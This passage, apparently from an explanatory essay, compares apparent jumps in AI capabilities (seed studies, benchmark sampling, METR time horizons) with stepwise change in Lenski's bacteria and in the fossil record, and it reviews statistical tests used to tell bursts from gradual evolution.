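The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replaced part of the final layers with random values. They then retrained 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level when questions made up 10% of the mixture.

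Random guessing gives 25% on these questions, so most of this jump came from learning to answer with a valid letter. The format of the test matters here, as it did for Du's exam results. But loss on the exam questions was also clustered, while loss on the training text varied smoothly around a single peak. We would expect this if the average hides all-or-nothing differences in particular skills.

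A third experiment shows that the chance of success can itself change steeply, so averaging over seeds doesn't always produce a gradual curve. Small models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler wrong rule moves the first one. "The unicorn that can sing does dance" becomes "Does the unicorn that can sing dance?" under the correct rule, but the wrong rule moves "can". When sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data, average accuracy across 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%.

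If these results extend to large models, some of the thresholds in the 2022 list of emergent abilities may partly reflect luck. GPT-3 had only one published model at each size, so nobody knows how often retraining the 13-billion-parameter model would have produced one that could add.

### Lenski's bacteria

Biologists have run a similar experiment with living lineages. The microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in identical flasks, each from a single cell. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh food, and the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 generations. The team regularly freezes samples that it can later revive, so the line of descent is certain and the ancestors can still be tested.

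Lenski and Travisano (1995), in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, measured fitness over the first 10,000 generations by making evolved bacteria compete with their revived ancestors. With samples every 500 generations, fitness in one population rose quickly and then flattened in a smooth curve. They then measured the first 2,000 generations of the same population every 100 generations, with more repeats, and a curve with three abrupt steps fitted the data very well.

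A new mutation can produce such a step while spreading at a steady rate. Suppose a mutation starts in one cell in ten million, and the ratio of mutants to other cells rises by 10% per generation. The mutants take 146 generations to reach a tenth of the population, and until then they hardly affect its average. They take only 46 more to go from a tenth to nine-tenths, and most of the visible change happens in that time.

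Cell size behaved the same way. In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski followed one population closely for 3,000 generations and found that size rose in steps. Scientific American reported their conclusion that rare beneficial mutations had swept through the population one after another. Critics objected that the scale was too fine, and that less frequent samples would have shown gradual growth. The earlier smooth curves support the critics' prediction, but the steps are still real. Eldredge warned that punctuated equilibrium described different processes from those in the flasks.

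Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, later found one of the mutations responsible for such changes in one of the twelve populations. It added a single letter of DNA, increased fitness by about 5%, and spread between generations 500 and 1,500. The mutation arose in one step in a single cell, but the share of the population carrying it rose continuously.

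A neural network has no exact equivalent of a mutation. Training changes its parameters by small amounts, so an abrupt improvement has to come from how those changes combine. The bacteria show that a coarse record can hide steps, but they aren't evidence that networks learn in steps.

The most famous change in the experiment took much longer. The food in the flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, some cells in one population evolved the ability to use it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that no other population had done so after 30 years.

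The new ability could have come from one extremely rare mutation or depended on earlier mutations in that population. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested the two explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. At least one earlier mutation had therefore made the ability easier to evolve, probably by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the citrate users appeared.

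Even then, the new ability was incomplete at first. Leon and colleagues describe a rudimentary use of citrate that later mutations refined. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that citrate users then lived alongside non-users for more than 10,000 generations. The sequence resembles grokking, in which a rapid gain follows a long preparation with little visible effect.

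Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether the ability to use citrate depended so heavily on history. In 2016, they and Dustin Van Hofwegen selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within about 100 generations. Their result suggests that the long wait depended on the selection for citrate use in Lenski's flasks as well as on the earlier mutations. It doesn't contradict the replays, because the conditions were different.

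The citrate case also counts against the idea that abilities appear strictly in order of usefulness. Citrate was an abundant food that nothing in the flask was eating, yet the bacteria evolved the ability to use it very late because other changes had to come first. Skills in a language model may depend on each other in the same way. Michaud and colleagues concede that a branching structure of prerequisites might be more realistic than their single ranking of skills.

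### From single skills to useful abilities

The main weakness of this third position is that its best evidence comes from very small models. Nanda's network had one layer and learned a single algorithm. Kangaslahti's largest model had 40 million parameters, and the researchers say that applying their method to much bigger models would take a lot of computing resources, partly because it needs so many checkpoints. The largest model in the random-seed study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers re-randomised only part of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 review, still lists scaling up and generalising among the open problems for research on models' internal workings.

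A larger model might learn in the same way, with more skills and therefore a smoother total. Or it might have several partial methods for the same task and improve by shifting gradually between them, so there might be no clear moment when it acquired the skill. The results from small models can't distinguish these possibilities.

An ability that people care about can depend on many skills. The loss is an average, so jumps in separate skills combine into a smooth curve. If a task gives credit for each of 20 skills, its score can also rise in 20 small steps. But if a task needs every skill at once, as an ARC-AGI-3 game does, its score can still jump when the model learns the last one.

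Michaud and colleagues use the quantization model to explain why some BIG-bench scores rose smoothly and others suddenly. Scores on a task should rise gradually if the task draws on skills from many parts of the ranking, and suddenly if it depends on one skill or on several that the language model learns at about the same time. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires identifying a task's skills and their ranks before seeing the curve.

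Training a frontier model dozens of times with different seeds, to see whether its abilities also fall into clusters, would test the third position more directly, but it would be too expensive.

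## How gaps in a record hide or create jumps

Lenski's team could choose how often to sample its bacteria, but palaeontologists depend on whatever rock has survived, and most people who study AI depend on whichever models developers release. A gap in either record can make gradual change look like a jump, or hide a real jump. Geologists have studied this problem for about a century, so they know a lot about which gaps are most misleading.

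### Missing layers

*Time Not Our Time* (Paola, Ganti and colleagues, 2018) describes a 300-metre section of Scottish sandstone that spans about 25 million years. The section contains at most a few thousand beds, each formed within minutes or a few hours. If 3,000 beds took three hours each, all the sand settled in about a year.

The sandstone has no obvious marks where the rest of the time is missing. Paola and colleagues think erosion accounts for only a minor part of the missing time in the rock record, and that for most of it sediment wasn't building up.

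These pauses also affect measurements of how fast sediment accumulates. In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such measurements. His main result, quoted in a Clastic Detritus blog post about the paper, *Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (2007), is that the average rate falls as the measured interval gets longer. Suppose a flood leaves ten centimetres of mud in one day and the next flood comes a century later. The rate is more than 36 metres a year measured over that day, but one millimetre a year measured over the century.

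For river deposits, the average rate falls with the interval in nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with a slope of −0.585. Each tenfold increase in the interval therefore cuts the average rate to about a quarter. *Self-affine time series* reports a similar slope, −0.5, for a model in which the land surface rises and falls at random.

Geologists use this slope to estimate how complete a record is. They divide its history into equal intervals and ask what share of them left any rock:

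completeness = (*s* / *T*)ᵐ

Here *s* is the length of one interval, *T* is the length of the whole record, and *m* is the slope without its minus sign. If *m* is 0.3, a 20-million-year record is 66% complete at intervals of five million years but only 41% complete at intervals of one million. *Sediment accumulation rates and high-resolution age-depth models* applied the formula to two combined records of rocks more than 500 million years old. At intervals of one million years, the record from Oman was about 22% complete and the one from China about 37%.

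Slow deposition can distort a fossil sequence even without a complete break. Malmgren's team found an apparent burst of change in *Globorotalia* plankton. MacLeod later revised the ages of the layers and found that the burst coincided with a stretch where sediment had built up slowly, which packed more time into less rock. With the new ages, the change was gradual, so this core is no longer evidence of a burst within a single line of descent.

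### Known histories in simulated limestone

Palaeontologists usually can't check how much a gap has distorted a lineage's history, because they don't know the true history. Niklas Hohmann and three colleagues avoided this problem in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024) by simulating both the evolution and the rock record.

They used a computer model of carbonate platforms, the broad limestone structures that marine organisms build in shallow tropical seas. When the sea level falls and exposes the top of a platform, limestone stops forming there, leaving a gap in the record. One simulated platform grew for two million years under slow, invented changes in sea level, which left a few very long gaps. The other grew for 2.58 million years under geologists' estimates of real sea levels, which changed faster and left shorter gaps.

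The researchers then simulated a trait that evolved in one of three ways. In stasis, it fluctuated around a fixed average. In a random walk, each change was independent of the last. Directional change was a random walk with a steady push one way. They produced 100 lineages of each kind at each of five distances from the shore.

They sampled 100 specimens from every metre of rock and assumed that sediment had built up at a constant rate, as palaeontologists often do. A statistical test then compared the three models of evolution and gave each a weight between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that it was the best of the three. They also ran the test on lineages without gaps, to see how taking more samples affected the results.

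| True history | Typical weight for the correct model, with gaps | Effect of more samples, without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Stasis | Above 0.9 at most sites | Rises above 0.9 after about 25 samples |
| Directional change | 0.87 to 0.99 on the first platform, above 0.99 on the second | Above 0.9 except with only five samples |
| Random walk | 0.6 to 0.7 | Falls from 0.8–1.0 with five samples to about 0.6 with 200 |

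At one site, the test selected directional change for 18% of the random walks, sometimes with a weight above 0.95. A palaeontologist with one such lineage would seem to have good evidence for a trend, even though the pattern arose by chance.

More samples made random walks harder to recognise. Hohmann and colleagues think this is probably because the models overlap. A directional model with its push set to zero is a random walk, so the directional model always fits at least as well. The test penalises it for having an extra parameter, but in a long series this penalty is so small that the random walk's weight can't exceed about 0.73, however many samples there are. In a very short series the penalty is much larger. With five samples, the test tended to classify everything as a random walk, including stasis and directional change, so its high score for real random walks was little evidence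 that it could recognise them.

The length of the longest gaps mattered much more than the total amount of missing time. The first platform was more complete on average, at 54% against 46%, but it distorted the lineages more because its longest gaps lasted almost four times as long. At two sites whose completeness differed by only two percentage points, directional lineages looked nearly intact at one and had large jumps at the other.

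In these lineages, the steady push added five units to the trait every million years, so a gap of half a million years produced a step of about 2.5 units. Five gaps of 100,000 years would remove the same amount of time but produce five steps of half a unit, which would be much easier to recognise as a trend. Lineages in stasis had no such steps because they accumulated no change during a gap.

The location of the gaps also mattered. When the sea was low, sediment stopped forming on top of the first platform but kept arriving on its outer slope. A palaeontologist who sampled both places could recover some of the history missing from the top.

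The jumps were obvious on the charts but hardly changed the test results. However, the test could not have identified a burst, because the researchers had not included a model with jumps among the options. Their results show that palaeontologists can often distinguish stasis from a trend in incomplete rock, but not that they can distinguish a real burst from a missing layer. The conditions were also favourable, since the simulation left out most erosion and used large, uniform samples. Real fossil series are usually shorter too, with a median of 14 samples in one compilation.

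A jump in the fossil record that coincides with a gap or slow deposition is open to doubt, but it can still be real. *The extended common cause* argues that a single physical process can both interrupt sedimentation and speed up evolution. In its model of an island with little sediment, a species evolves quickly when its range is small and broken up, and slowly when its range is large. This produces a pattern like the one Gould saw in Bermuda's snails, without any new species forming.

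### Mixed shells and early disappearances

Burrowing animals move shells up and down after burial, which can make an abrupt change look gradual. *A decline in molluscan carbonate production* found that in cores from the Gulf of Trieste, in the northern Adriatic, shells had moved across more than 80 centimetres of sediment. The spread of ages within a layer was typically two to five times what slow burial alone would produce.

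Suppose the shells of a species suddenly widen from 10 to 12 millimetres. Burrowing animals then mix the sediment, so that one shell in four is wide just below the level of the change and three in four are wide just above it. The averages of successive samples are 10, 10.5, 11.5 and 12 millimetres, which looks like gradual change. But no shell is 11 millimetres wide, so measuring the shells one by one would reveal the step. Zhao and colleagues did much the same for AI when they looked at each training run separately and found two clusters instead of a smooth average.

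Measuring individuals can also mislead, because a few specimens can easily miss the intermediates. Kirtland Turner, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic assessment of the rapidity of PETM onset*, studied this problem in sediment from the start of a rapid global warming about 56 million years ago. A large release of carbon changed the mix of carbon isotopes in the sea, and therefore in the shells of plankton. In a core from the Southern Ocean, the isotope values of the bulk sediment changed gradually, but individual shells of surface-dwelling plankton had either the old value or the new one. Some researchers had concluded from the shells that the release was practically instantaneous.

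Kirtland Turner and colleagues simulated changes of different lengths, including the mixing of sediment by burrowing animals, and sampled five shells from every two centimetres. At the rate they assumed for this part of the core, two centimetres took 4,000 years to accumulate. Almost none of the simulated records contained an intermediate shell when the change lasted 3,000 years or less, but half did when it lasted 5,000 years. The lack of intermediate shells in the core therefore suggests that the change took less than about 5,000 years, but it need not have been instantaneous.

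Extinctions can also look more gradual than they were. The last known fossil of a species is nearly always older than its last living member, and the gap tends to be longer for rare species. A species found in nine out of ten samples has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of the last two before it dies out. A species found in one out of ten has a 35% chance of being absent from all of the last ten. Species that died out together will therefore seem to disappear one after another. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect.

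Paleontologists can test whether gaps in the fossil record make a sudden extinction look gradual by comparing common species with rare ones. *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica* did this for molluscs from the end of the dinosaurs' era. The most common species mostly disappear immediately below the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary, and the species that seem to vanish earlier are mostly rare, as one would expect if the extinction was sudden.

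Gaps can also make it look as if species died out suddenly when none did. In *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions*, Nawrot, Scarponi and colleagues (2018) examined four cores from the Po Plain in Italy containing 119 mollusc species, all still alive. They imagined that every species had died out today, so in a perfect record all 119 would reach the top of the cores, but only six did. The last fossils of the others formed clusters, often where sediment had built up slowly or the local habitat had changed with sea level. Standard tests wrongly identified these clusters as separate waves of extinction.

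A later review, *Forty years later*, considers the Signor–Lipps effect unlikely to create false peaks of extinction. That is compatible with the Italian result, because Nawrot and colleagues found that random sampling alone could not explain the clusters.

### Why the rate of evolution depends on the interval

Measured rates of evolution also fall as the interval gets longer, as Sadler's deposition rates do. Biologists calculate these rates by dividing the change in a trait by the time it took. How quickly the rate falls, if at all, depends on the kind of change. Directional change builds up in proportion to time, so the rate stays the same. In a random walk, many of the steps cancel out, so the typical net change grows only with the square root of time. In stasis, the net change does not grow.

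| Kind of change | Net change when the interval is 100 times longer | Rate | Slope on log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 100 times larger | The same | 0 |
| Random walk | 10 times larger | One tenth | −0.5 |
| Stasis | The same | One hundredth | −1 |

Philip Gingerich, who had studied the Wyoming mammals, applied this method to the brains of human ancestors in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022). He combined measurements of 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years and calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates. The slope was −0.712, between the values for a random walk and stasis, even though brain volume on the fitted trend almost quadrupled.

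The long-term rate was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Extending the slope back to a single generation gave a rate of 0.15, more than 1,000 times as high. A biologist who compared a rate from a field study with one from fossils, without allowing for the difference in time interval, could easily conclude that evolution had sped up greatly.

Gingerich then grouped the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, smoothed the result slightly, and found two long periods of stasis, each followed by a period of growth. The single slope for all 3.2 million years had hidden these changes of pace.

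When biologists compare rates of evolution from many studies, the slope of rate against time interval, on logarithmic scales, is usually close to −1. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, explains that a slope of −1 means the total change is about the same over a few generations as over millions. Bell thinks selection is often strong but keeps changing direction, which would help explain how living populations can evolve quickly while fossil species stay much the same.

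O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, give a less interesting reason for the slope. Every measured difference includes some error, and this error is no larger over a million years than over ten. The measured rate is therefore roughly

(true change + error) / time

Little true change happens over a short interval, so error makes up most of the measured change, and dividing it by a short time produces a high rate. Over longer intervals, the error's contribution to the rate falls in inverse proportion to the interval's length, which gives a slope of −1 without any biological cause.

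To test this, O'Meara and Beaulieu took five sets of published rates and randomly reassigned the amounts of change to different intervals. The largest set had 5,886 measurements of body size. A curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the rates, and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained an average of 85.6%. The true change could be distinguished from the noise only over very long intervals.

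The test is good evidence that these charts reveal little about the pace of evolution, but weaker evidence that error is the cause. If populations fluctuate around a fixed average, as Bell's account would suggest, the amount of change is also unrelated to the time it took, so shuffling would again make little difference. Repeated measurements of the same population could separate the two explanations by showing how large the error is. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing rates over equal intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention a study that compared bird extinctions over 100-year windows and did not find the highest rate in the present.

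Error has the same effect on the apparent pace of AI. Suppose models improve by 12 points a year on a benchmark, and each score has a typical error of three points. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of about four points. For two models released a month apart, that error could easily make one point of progress look like five, which is a rate of 60 points a year. For models released two years apart, it would change the estimated rate by only about two points a year.

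### Sparse model sizes and small tests

Gaps between model sizes can hide the middle of a curve. Suppose a model's success rate on a task follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in computing power. The odds of success then rise by a factor of 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. If a developer trains only two models, a hundredfold apart in computing power and each a factor of ten from the curve's midpoint, their odds of success are 1:81 and 81:1, so they score about 1% and 99%. A true discontinuity could produce the same two scores.

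If the developer had chosen the two sizes without regard to the midpoint, there would be an even chance that one of them scored between 10% and 90%. If each model were no more than ten times the size of the one before, at least one would certainly score in that range, as long as the models covered the whole rise.

The shape of a chart also depends on where the tested models fall on the underlying curve. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers often test Google's PaLM at only three sizes, 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Suppose success on some task rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in parameters. If it reaches 50% at 62 billion, the three models score 2%, 50% and 98%, which looks like a steady climb. If it reaches 50% at 22 billion, they score 12%, 88% and almost 100%, which looks like a jump followed by a plateau.

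*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) limits its conclusions about emergence to the model sizes tested, because someone could in theory train models of intermediate size.

A small test can hide early improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues named this as a second cause of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric. A test with 100 questions can't produce a score between 0 and 1%. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, the chance that it fails all 100 questions is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

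| True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Chance of scoring zero on 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | Almost none |
| 10% | Almost none | Almost none |

Suppose the four rows are four successive models, each ten times as likely to succeed as the one before. On 100 questions they would typically score about 0%, 0%, 1% and 10%. The test would usually miss the first improvement, even though it was proportionally as large as the others. A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether.

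Rare species seem to disappear from the fossil record before they die out, which is called the Signor–Lipps effect. Similarly, an AI ability seems to appear later than it arose if models rarely succeed at using it. If several abilities began to develop at the same model size but with different success rates, small tests would tend to detect them one at a time as models grew. A single sudden change could then look like gradual improvement.

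### Which gaps can be filled

Gaps within a training run are the easiest to fill, because a developer can save as many checkpoints as it has room to store. Researchers can test these checkpoints again years later with better methods, as they can with the frozen ancestors in Lenski's bacteria experiment. But if the developer didn't save a checkpoint during the run, anyone who wants it later must repeat the run, and the model might develop differently with a different random seed.

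Researchers can train models of intermediate sizes afterwards if they have the original data, the training method and enough money. This is practical for small models but very expensive for the largest. The new models must also differ from the old ones only in size, or a change in the training method might look like an effect of scale.

Anyone with access to a model can ask it more questions or give it more attempts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a stated level. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that models typically attempt each of about 230 tasks eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. A model with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. More attempts would improve the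 estimate for that task, but they wouldn't show how the model performs on kinds of task that aren't in the test.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The extra tasks made the estimates for recent models significantly more precise. But METR did not retest every earlier model, partly because some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. Improving a test can therefore leave new gaps in the older part of a record.

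Outside researchers can't fill the gaps left by models that a developer never releases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models but skips some because METR has limited capacity. Outsiders could still test the skipped models until the developer retires them, or afterward if it has published the weights.

This has already affected the dispute over GPT-3's arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had reported that three-digit addition began with the 13-billion-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test that model in 2023 because OpenAI was not offering public access to it.

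## How palaeontologists tested jumps against drift, and what they left unsettled

In 1980 John Cisne and colleagues reported a pulse of change in the trilobite *Flexicalymene*, after counting the tail rings of fossils from about two million years of rock. In 2001 Jeffrey Levinton cited the same fossils as an example of gradual change. Both sides had the same data, so gaps in the rock record can't explain the disagreement. Gene Hunt, in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, blames such disputes on purely verbal models of evolution. Nobody had defined a pulse or gradual change precisely enough to tell which one fit the data.

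### From verdicts by eye to rival models

Palaeontologists had been designing statistical tests since the late 1970s. Most started by assuming that a trait follows a random walk. A sequence counted as a trend if it moved significantly further than a random walk would, and as stasis if it moved significantly less. Most fossil sequences are short, so the tests could seldom rule out a random walk and had little influence.

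In 2006 Hunt, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, proposed a method that gives no model this head start. Each kind of evolution gets its own equation, where *x*ₜ is the trait's average at step *t*:

- Stasis: *x*ₜ = *m* + *e*ₜ
- Random walk: *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ, with an average step of zero
- Directional change: *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ, with an average step of *d*

In stasis, *m* is a fixed level and *e*ₜ is a new random fluctuation each time, so a high value in one sample doesn't make a high value in the next any more likely. In the other two models, each value starts from the one before, so changes accumulate. If each step has variance *v*, then after *T* steps the trait has moved by *dT* on average, with variance *vT*.

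The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data that researchers found. Each equation predicts a bell curve of possible values for every sample. A model has a high likelihood if its curves are narrow and the real values lie near the middle of them. The calculation also allows for sampling error, which comes from measuring only a few specimens per layer and made up 44% of the variation in the average sequence that Hunt examined.

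Extra parameters can only improve a model's fit, so researchers use a score that penalises each one:

AIC = 2*K* − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here *K* is the number of parameters, and the lowest score wins. For short sequences they add a correction, where *n* is the number of data points:

AICc = AIC + 2*K*(*K* + 1) / (*n* − *K* − 1)

Finally, they convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. A model two points behind the leader gets about 37% of the leader's weight.

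Suppose a shell's width, measured without error, changes by +3, −1, +2, +1, −2, +3, +1, −1, +2 and +2 tenths of a millimetre over ten equal intervals. The shell ends up one millimetre wider, which looks like a trend.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | AICc | Weight from AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | −20.86 | 43.73 | 44.23 | 0.52 |
| Directional change | 2 | −19.34 | 42.67 | 44.39 | 0.48 |

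The directional model fits better and has the lower AIC, but the correction for short sequences puts the random walk slightly ahead. The weights are too close to decide between the models from only ten changes.

None of these three models includes a burst. Hunt (2008), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, defined a burst as a temporary change in the rules, in which stasis stops, the trait shifts, and stasis resumes at a new level. If the shift is too quick to appear in any sample, the model needs four parameters: the two levels, the size of the fluctuations and the time of the shift.

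When Hunt applied this method to *Flexicalymene*, the burst got a weight of 0.505, the random walk 0.375, directional change 0.119 and stasis almost nothing. These weights favour Cisne's interpretation only narrowly, so the trait could have followed a random walk with no burst.

MindTheGap's tutorial *Trait Evolution* compares nine models in one example. A trend followed by stasis has the highest likelihood, but it needs six parameters and gets a weight of only 0.112. A random walk followed by stasis gets 0.469, and a burst between two periods of stasis gets 0.416. In both leading models, the way the trait evolves changes part-way through the sequence, but the models differ in what happens before the change.

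### Surveys of hundreds of sequences

A common method let palaeontologists count how often each model of change fit best. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted the three basic models to 251 sequences from 53 lineages, mostly molluscs, mammals and microscopic sea creatures. Directional change fit best in only 5% of the sequences.

*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) analysed 709 sequences, adding to the basic models bursts and others in which the mode of evolution shifts partway through. Kjetil Voje used only the three basic models on a separate collection of 450 sequences, published in 2016.

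| Survey | Sequences | Stasis throughout | Directional change throughout | Random walk or a more complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2007 | 251 | 46% | 5% | 49% |
| Hunt and colleagues, 2015 | 709 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| Voje, 2016 | 450 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

The last two collections partly overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, sustained trends are rare in all three surveys. They are probably even rarer in nature, because palaeontologists hoping to document evolution have tended to publish sequences that show change.

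Stasis is common, but it fits best in fewer than half the sequences. Including sequences with stasis for only part of their length raises its share in the 2015 survey to 63%. The same adjustment raises directional change only from 9% to 13%. In nearly half of the sequences where stasis fits best, sampling error alone could account for all the variation, so the trait may not have evolved at all. Stasis also fits best less often in longer sequences, which suggests that many traits eventually change.

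Each sequence records one trait, and Hunt's 251 sequences average almost five per lineage. If one event altered the length, width and thickness of a shell, it could appear in the survey three times. The emergent tasks in BIG-bench raised the same problem, since many may have depended on a single improvement in learning from examples.

The method can also miss a weak trend. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, points out that such a trend looks like noise in closely spaced samples and becomes clear only in widely spaced ones. If the average step is a tenth of the steps' standard deviation, about 46% of single steps go against the trend, but only about 2% of the changes between samples 400 steps apart do. Hunt raises the separate possibility that directional change is frequent but usually too brief to show up in fossil samples.

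Human skulls show how fragile a conclusion from few data points can be. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, sorted 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls into eight groups and fitted six models. In the line leading to modern humans, the main measure of braincase shape changed in a fairly straight line over time, but the random walk got a weight of 0.961 and directional change 0.036.

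However, that line has only six groups, and the Neanderthal line has five. When Hubbe and Harvati removed the oldest group from the Neanderthal line, or merged its two Neanderthal groups, the best models became a burst and a pull towards a preferred form.

The correction for short sequences may explain this reversal. Both new winners normally have four parameters. With four groups, *n* − *K* − 1 is −1, so the formula gives each of them a bonus of 40 points instead of a penalty. With five groups it divides by zero, and with six it gives each a penalty of 40. If Hubbe and Harvati used the standard formula, these two models were almost certain to lose with the full data and win with the reduced data.

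Gingerich found two periods of growth in brain volumes, from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again after 0.7 million years ago. His findings don't directly contradict the skull results, because he used a different method and different measurements. But if his phases are right, no model with one constant rule could describe the whole history well.

### Whether the winning model fits at all

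The lowest score identifies the best model on the list, but every model on the list may be bad. Voje's *Assessing adequacy of models of phyletic evolution in the fossil record* (2018) therefore presents tests of whether a winning model also describes the data adequately. If a trait is in stasis, for example, its fluctuations should come in no particular order. A sequence that stays above its average for the first half and below it for the second fits stasis poorly, even if the random walk and the trend fit worse.

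Across 300 sequences, the best-fitting model passed all the adequacy tests in 219, or 73%. The pass rate was highest for random walks, at 81%, followed by directional change at 76% and stasis at 64%. In a larger set of 572 sequences, stasis fit best in 263 but passed the tests in only 172 of those, or about 30% of the full set.

Fossil sticklebacks show what can happen when the right model isn't among those being compared. Michael Bell's team collected about 5,000 of these small fish from a mine in an ancient lake bed. The lake had left one countable layer a year, so the researchers could follow the fish at intervals of 250 years. The fish lost much of their bony armour after entering the lake, and independent evidence suggested that selection favoured the loss. Yet numerous tests failed to detect directional change.

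Those tests looked for a steady push, but selection towards a new optimum produces a different curve. The trait changes quickly at first and slows down as it gets close. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model describes this pattern, and *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, a study of body size in colonial sea animals, lists it among the standard options. In its simplest form, without the random steps, the expected value is

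*x*ₜ = optimum + (start − optimum) × exp(−*at*)

where *a* is the strength of the pull. If *a* is 0.001 per year, half of the distance is gone after about 700 years and nine-tenths after 2,300.

In 2008, Hunt and Bell's group found that this model fitted the data better than the random walk, with a model weight above 0.99. Selection was weak, with fitness differences of at most a few per cent. Hunt adds that the same event would look like an unsampled burst in a coarser record.

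Model comparison overturned an earlier conclusion that the plankton *Truncorotalia* changed gradually. In *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia*, Bicknell and colleagues compared nine models using 1,459 shells. For the main measure of shape, a random walk followed by stasis had a weight of 0.916, compared with 0.012 for a steady trend. For the second measure, the leading model was a burst of change between two periods of stasis, with a weight of 0.512.

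The shift falls just after an interval with no normal specimens, and exactly where the team switched from one drill hole to another less than ten metres away. The team considers it unlikely that a different population moved in then, but can't exclude it. The weight of 0.916 doesn't account for this possibility, because it measures only how well the models on the list fit the shells.

Sparse data also make it hard to estimate how strong a trend is, even with the right model. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) found that with realistic measurement errors, the variance of the steps is extremely difficult to recover. The estimate often comes out negative, which is impossible for a variance, so researchers have to set it to zero. The model then treats evolution as a perfectly regular trend plus sampling error, and can overstate or understate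 the directional change.

### Change along the branches of a tree

The surveys follow lineages that don't split, so they can't test the other half of punctuated equilibrium, that change in form is concentrated where species split. That requires a family tree. A simple model treats the variance of the total change along a lineage as

*vT* + *bN*

where *vT* is the random walk within species, *N* is the number of splits, and *b* is the variance of the extra pulse at each one. If *v* is 1 per million years and *b* is 4, a species four million years after its only split owes half of this variance to the pulse.

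The best-known evidence for such pulses, Cheetham's study of the bryozoan *Metrarabdotos*, now looks less secure. Voje and colleagues reanalysed it in 2020 and found that the result depended on how one handles missing data and combines different kinds of traits. According to the University of Oslo, they concluded that the animals evolved gradually before, during and after the formation of new species.

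In 2013 Hunt tried a similar approach on *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of tiny deep-sea crustaceans, with 51 populations from 14 lineages. He measured features that mostly were not used to define the species, which avoids the circularity of looking for pulses in the features used to tell species apart. By the best estimates, nearly all of the change in the main measure of shape happened at splits, compared with almost none for the second measure and about half for body size. But for the second measure and for body size, the plausible range ran from nearly 0 to almost 100%, so even this unusually good fossil record was not enough to settle the question for most traits.

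Other researchers work mainly from the shape of the tree. One common method raises the length of every branch to a power, κ. If κ is 1, change is proportional to time. If κ is 0, every branch has the same expected amount of change however long it lasted, as it would if all change happened at splits.

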